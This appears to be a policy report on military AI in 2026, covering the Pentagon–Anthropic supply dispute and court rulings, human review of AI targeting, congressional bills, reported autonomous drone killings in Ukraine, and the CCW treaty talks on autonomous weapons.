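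NSPM-11 addresses that last worry by requiring contracts to prevent suppliers from disabling or degrading essential systems without federal approval, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with its policy. The clause on disabling systems would address the risk of a sudden shutdown without labeling the company a security risk. It would be less useful against a hidden change to the model, which only testing could reveal.

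Refusing to sell a product for a particular purpose is also different from giving orders to an army. The Pentagon could still buy another model, and it quickly did. The harder question is whether the Pentagon could punish the company for refusing, rather than just end the contract.

The appeal to elected government would be stronger if Congress had made the rules. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Senator Mark Kelly told defence officials Congress had set no clear legal framework for using AI in lethal operations. "Any lawful use" is therefore a weaker limit than it sounds. The law of war still applies, but the requirement for human judgment is a department policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite after a supplier has agreed to every lawful use.

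### What other companies accepted

OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon soon after Hegseth's order against Anthropic. Human Rights Watch reports that OpenAI accepted "any lawful use". This left the government to set the limits, although a company can still build refusals into its model.

Less is known about the terms for Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, which the Pentagon also offers on its chatbot portal. The January policy was meant to apply to suppliers generally, but a model's presence on the portal does not show what its maker agreed to or whether the military can use the model for targeting. Google had earlier let its Project Maven contract lapse, while Anthropic tried to remain a supplier and keep its conditions.

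Some campaigners want companies to go much further. CADE's *Rights groups call for halt to AI use in military* describes a joint statement in which Amnesty International, Access Now and other signatories ask technology companies not to supply any AI decision-support systems for targeting people. Anthropic's terms were permissive by that standard, because they did not rule out software that recommends whom to attack.

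### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's designation and a parallel one made under a different law. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that the parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

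The rulings are compatible because they concern separate designations. A government can have a real security concern about a supplier and still act unlawfully by punishing the supplier for its speech. But the appeals court's reasoning could apply to many other companies, including those that accepted the Pentagon's terms, because any company that trains and updates a model has some influence over how the model behaves.

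The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that Anthropic requested the rehearing on October 13. The September ruling still stood in mid-November. The case is about the government's powers over its suppliers, so it is unlikely to settle how reliable a model must be before it may choose whom to kill.

### Is a person's approval enough?

Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that he was confident there was a human in the loop during US strikes. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a September 16 hearing questioned whether a human in the loop would be enough.

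The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives, held the hearing. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon or an AI supplier, who might have explained how long reviewers take and how often they refuse.

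Rights groups argue that review becomes a formality when software produces targets faster than people can examine them. The pace on the first day of the Iran campaign doesn't prove this happened there, because the time available for each target depends on the number of reviewers. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, too fast for a single reviewer to do much. Twenty teams working around the clock would have almost 29 minutes per target, about enough for a basic check.

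Human review can fail for reasons other than a lack of time. Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike. If that is right, the strike was approved even though someone had already raised the relevant doubt.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress had introduced several bills before the hearing. The most detailed text is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence policy bill, which the committee finished on June 10. Liang describes its main provisions:

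- The Pentagon would have to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment" by law and not only by policy.
- Operators would need to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control.
- The military would keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a register of failures and near misses.
- AI could not make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The first provision would put a firmer limit on "any lawful use", because the Pentagon could no longer drop the requirement on its own. The draft also covers military AI more broadly. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* said the department would now need some governance of the decision-support tools it used to plan strikes in Iran. The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House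 version asks the Pentagon to update its directive and leaves more of the detail to the department.

On July 17, two Democrats and a Republican in the House introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon. Because these are alternatives, the bill might allow an autonomous weapon to attack without a person approving the individual attack, as long as someone watches the weapon and can stop it.

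The same bill would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. This is closer to the problem in Gaza and Iran, but the outdated record behind the Minab strike was a non-AI source. A commander who checked Maven's recommendation against that record would have found that the two agreed. For the check to catch such an error, the law would have to require a source that is recent and independent of the one the software used.

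In the summer, Liang was unsure whether the Senate text would get through Congress. Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

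## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons and the drone attacks before them

While Congress debated how closely a person must watch an AI-enabled weapon, reports from Ukraine described two attacks in which nobody made the final choice of target. In 2024, a Ukrainian test reportedly killed at least two Russian soldiers near Bakhmut. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia. That November, states met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

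### The test near Bakhmut

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, described the test to New Scientist magazine in June 2026. Ten quadcopters in "Terminator mode" flew to the front near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut. They cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked what they found. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying "Everything it sees will be killed" and reports that his company has not repeated the test.

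According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the claim comes from Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. He sells drones, so he has an interest in making them sound effective. The operators had no video feed, so someone must have established the deaths another way, perhaps with a second drone.

Ukraine's official position is that it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without a person. But its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that the armed forces are testing such systems in Russian-annexed Crimea, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. No deaths from those tests are publicly known. Fedorov's statement makes the Bakhmut story more plausible but does not confirm it.

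Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that autonomous drones had probably never killed anyone before. However, Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) mentions the reported use of a Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya, which a UN panel described in 2021. It is hard to know whether there were other, unreported cases, because a drone that attacks without a link to its operator leaves few records.

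### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence for the second attack is better. A small Russian Molniya drone was heading for a petrol station when it hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) relies on drone experts, Ukrainian commanders and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

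The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Wreckage from these attacks had no antennas, but it had cameras and Jetson Orin minicomputers, which the US chipmaker Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Reporters photographed the computers in two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed the model. But Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article.

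A drone with a camera and no antenna may choose its own target, or it may only find its way to preset coordinates by comparing the ground with stored pictures. The code is therefore the most important evidence. Ukrainian officials say the computer was not encrypted, so they could read what kinds of object its developers had trained it to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. This account comes from one side in the war, and no outside expert appears to have published a check of the code.

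Operators still chose which petrol station to send the drone to, and the software was supposed to pick the exact object there, most likely a propane tank. That makes the drone harder to classify than the headlines suggest. Under the US directive, a drone that picks one military tank from a formation chosen by an operator is only semi-autonomous. A lawyer could argue that the same applies to this drone, so a treaty with a similar definition might not cover it.

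The drone never reached the propane tanks, so the three people died because of a navigation error, not because the software mistook them for something else. If the drone had reached the tanks, the software could have recognised them by their shape, but the shape wouldn't have shown whose fuel was inside or who was standing next to them. A propane tank may be a military objective if it supplies an army unit, but not if it supplies taxis. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, argues that treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime.

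Human control protects civilians only if the person in control is trying to spare them. A pilot with a live picture might have seen the three people and turned away. However, local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks in these trials, so a pilot with the same orders might have attacked anyway.

Some experts argue the opposite, that weapons should be required to carry AI. They say a weapon with AI can check what it is about to hit, which an artillery shell cannot do. This resembles Galliott and Scholz's proposal for a weapon that turns away when it detects a red cross. The argument depends on the software being designed to detect reasons not to strike, and the reports contain no evidence that the drone in Zaporizhzhia had such a function.

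### A treaty process that any member can block

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and later gave the subject to a group of governmental experts. Blanchard and Bruun note that this group has mostly avoided including AI in its definition of autonomous weapons, although the debate is mainly about AI that would let weapons operate in open, changing surroundings and target individual people.

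The members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision that the other 127 support. The rule is useful because a treaty on autonomous weapons would achieve little without the countries most likely to build them, and those countries are more likely to join if they can veto terms they dislike. But it also allows a country that wants no treaty to prolong the talks indefinitely.

States that lose patience with the Geneva talks can negotiate a treaty outside the Convention, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined either treaty, and deminers in Ukraine are now clearing both kinds of weapon.

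### "Meaningful human control"

The phrase "meaningful human control", which dominates these talks, comes from Article 36, a British organisation named after the rule on reviewing new weapons. It began using the phrase in 2013, as campaigners were starting to call for a ban. The idea was to ask what people must still do in each attack, which is easier to discuss than how clever a machine must be to count as autonomous. Article 36 included the word "meaningful" to rule out cases where a person simply presses a button because a light has come on.

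Many states and the ICRC have adopted the phrase, but the United States has preferred to speak of human judgment, as its own directive does. The difference matters because a commander can exercise judgment entirely before launch, while control suggests that someone can still step in afterwards. The operators in Zaporizhzhia chose a petrol station before launch and could do nothing once the drone was flying, so they arguably exercised very bad judgment but had no control.

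The phrase is also weak because states with very different positions can endorse it, each deciding for itself what "meaningful" means. It becomes a usable rule only when a text specifies what the person must know and be able to do.

### What the draft text asks for

The expert group has been working on a "rolling text", which its chair revises between meetings. The 2025 versions define autonomous weapons much as the ICRC does. They would rule out weapons that nobody could use without breaking the law of war. For other autonomous weapons, they call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a compromise between the terms "judgement" and "control".

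Under the draft, this means in part that users would limit the types of target, how long the weapon operates, and the area and scale of the operation. States would also train the people who use these weapons and take steps against automation bias, since a supervisor who trusts the weapon too much may not stop it in time.

Limits on area and time reduce the number of things a weapon can mistake for a target. Suppose a drone searches for tanks where there are five ordinary vehicles per square kilometre, and its software mistakes 1% of them for tanks. If it searches A square kilometres, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99^(5A).

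| Area searched | Ordinary vehicles seen | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km² | 10 | 10% |
| 10 km² | 50 | 39% |
| 40 km² | 200 | 87% |

A longer flight has the same effect as a larger area, because new vehicles keep driving in. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so it wouldn't apply to a drone that keeps misreading the same common type of lorry. Tight limits also don't help if the commander chooses a bad place, as in Zaporizhzhia, where the drone had only one petrol station to search.

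Castellanos-Jankiewicz finds a gap in the latest version of the text. The text covers human control before and during deployment, but jamming can cut the link to a drone, leaving only the decisions made before launch as human control. The commander has never seen the actual target, and nobody can check afterwards what the drone detected. Prosecutors would struggle to prove intent if such a weapon killed someone in a way its commander had not foreseen. The text also places no responsibility on the companies that build the systems.

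The objection about jamming is only partly convincing. Limits on time and area need a link least of all the safeguards, because engineers can program a drone to shut down after ten minutes or when it leaves a set zone. Evidence can also survive a lost link. The unencrypted computers in Zaporizhzhia reportedly showed what developers had trained the drones to attack. Investigators might never have learned as much about a human pilot's intentions. But an army that expects an investigation can encrypt the computers in its next drones, so a duty to keep readable records would be a useful addition to the draft.

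### The ICRC, the United States and Russia

Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. It would restrict all others, for example by allowing them to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and only where there are no civilians. A person would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

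The legal news service Jurist reported that the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions at the November conference. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that the law of war already governs these weapons. In an earlier working paper, it had argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

The two Ukrainian cases show what separates the approaches.

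| | Drones that hunt soldiers, as near Bakhmut | Drone that hunts propane tanks, as in Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC proposal | Illegal, because the weapon targets people | Outside the proposed limits, because a propane tank is not military by nature and civilians were nearby |
| Existing law, with or without voluntary norms | Lawful if the attackers can distinguish soldiers from civilians and spare those who are wounded or surrendering | Unlawful unless the station served a military purpose and the expected civilian harm was not excessive |

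A new treaty would therefore make more difference near Bakhmut than in Zaporizhzhia. Soldiers are generally lawful targets, so existing law allows an attack on them if the drone can meet those conditions. A drone that kills "everything it sees" can't meet them unless its commander knows that only active fighters are in the area. In Zaporizhzhia, existing law already clearly prohibited the attack if the petrol station had no military use, and a government that ignored that law might ignore a new treaty too.

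Opponents of a treaty also question whether it could be enforced. Small Wars Journal advises Washington against focusing on a total ban, which adversaries might ignore or get around, and proposes international standards for testing and accountability. Verification would be difficult because, if "Terminator mode" is only a software setting, an inspector cannot tell from the outside whether a drone has it.

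Supporters reply that the law of war was not designed for automated targeting. Lawyers still disagree about whether it allows a machine to pick the target, and a clear ban on machines targeting people would settle that question for one group of weapons. A ban would also give a government that wants to comply a definite rule to put in its orders and contracts. A voluntary norm does this less well because a government can drop it when a war starts.

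The ICRC's rule on supervision would put an army under heavy jamming at a disadvantage, since a drone without a link to its operator cannot satisfy it. Ukraine and Russia have turned to such drones partly because each jams the other's signals and hunts its pilots. A state fighting for survival is unlikely to accept the rule unless it believes its enemy will follow it too.

### What the conference decided

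The Convention's Seventh Review Conference ended on November 21, 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Jurist reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other major military powers blocked it.

The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. States will decide whether the instrument is a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only when the drafting ends.

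Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, and the Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots criticised a diluted mandate that delays a ban on weapons that target people.

The new mandate is a small advance on the previous one, from 2023, which asked the group to formulate "elements" of an instrument without prejudging its nature. The group can now write the instrument itself, but the new mandate also leaves its legal force undecided. States that object to a binding protocol can still block one in 2028.

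Support for a treaty is nevertheless broad. Jurist reports that the campaign Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states "supporting or open to" a binding instrument, though the title of the campaign's own announcement, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, leaves out "open to". A state that is open to negotiating may still reject the final terms, so the number ready to sign is probably lower. If all 98 belong to the Convention, they make up just over three quarters of its members, a comfortable majority in any forum that took votes.

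### Decision support stays mostly outside

The draft covers only autonomous weapons. Maven and Lavender mostly fall outside it because they leave the approval to a person, no matter how little that person checks. Moffett argues that such decision-making software has so far been more controversial, and deadlier for civilians, than autonomous weapons.

States have discussed the wider use of military AI in other forums. A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, for which Human Rights Watch wrote its briefing. Earlier efforts include a US-led political declaration in 2023, a series of summits on responsible military AI and a Paris declaration in 2025. Human Rights Watch complains that these efforts address "responsibility" only in the abstract and risk obscuring states' existing legal duties.

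Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. It gives three main reasons:

- Armies adopt the software faster than anyone can test it, and tests in simulations give only a partial picture of how it might fail.
- The speed and scale of AI-supported attacks can make proper precautions impossible. An army that chooses a faster method should not be able to use the resulting time pressure as an excuse for skipping checks.
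- The software can weaken the judgment that the law requires. Users may trust a result too much and have no way to see that the data behind it are wrong.

The second reason is the most useful legally. Attackers must take "feasible" precautions, and a commander under fire can truthfully say there was no time for more. That defense is much weaker for a headquarters that bought software to produce more targets without hiring more people to review them.

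To end the moratorium, states would have to ensure, among other things, that the data are reliable and lawfully collected, that results are explainable and traceable, and that users can mentally keep up with the pace of work. The last condition could be made measurable, for example by limiting how many targets one reviewer may approve in an hour. The platforms could log the approvals, but time spent on a file would not prove that an officer reviewed it, because the officer could leave it open for half an hour without reading it.

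There are serious objections to covering decision support in a treaty. Blanchard and Bruun show that it differs from autonomous weapons in ways that affect regulation. An autonomous weapon acts only during the attack, whereas decision-support software is used across several phases. A limit on flight time or search area has no obvious equivalent for a program that helps staff build target lists over several months.

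The scope of a moratorium would also be hard to define. Human Rights Watch itself describes military AI as a set of networked, layered systems and warns against treating it as a single weapon. If an analyst uses image recognition to find a launcher and then confirms it by eye, states could disagree about whether AI was "the basis" of the decision. An army could continue as before under a narrow reading of that phrase, as long as a person signed off on the decision. But a broad reading might stop staff from using software that helps them identify targets more accurately or choose a safer time to attack.

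Some of the conditions may be impossible to meet. If current models cannot reliably explain their results, a moratorium that lasts until they can is close to a ban. Human Rights Watch could answer that an army has no right to rely on a tool it doesn't understand when lives are at stake. That argument is stronger for a system like Lavender than for one that spots tanks, because analysts can check the tank-spotting results.

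Negotiators also have a tactical reason to be cautious about adding software like Maven to the talks. The United States already uses Maven across its armed forces and has opposed a binding treaty on the much narrower subject of autonomous weapons. Adding software it relies on every day would give it another reason to refuse, and under the consensus rule its refusal could block agreement on both the weapons and the software.

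Blanchard and Bruun think states could add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. They think the similarities and differences between decision support and autonomous weapons could justify any of these options, and that the choice will depend on political will. They recommend that states consider whether a separate process is needed and draw on the lessons of the autonomous-weapons talks.

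A separate process would at least keep a dispute over Maven from blocking a ban on drones that hunt people. It could start with another of Human Rights Watch's demands, that states disclose what part AI plays in their use of force and how it affects civilians. States could do this without first agreeing on what counts as a weapon. The General Assembly could call for disclosure by majority vote, but its resolutions do not bind states, so armies that keep such details secret could ignore the request.
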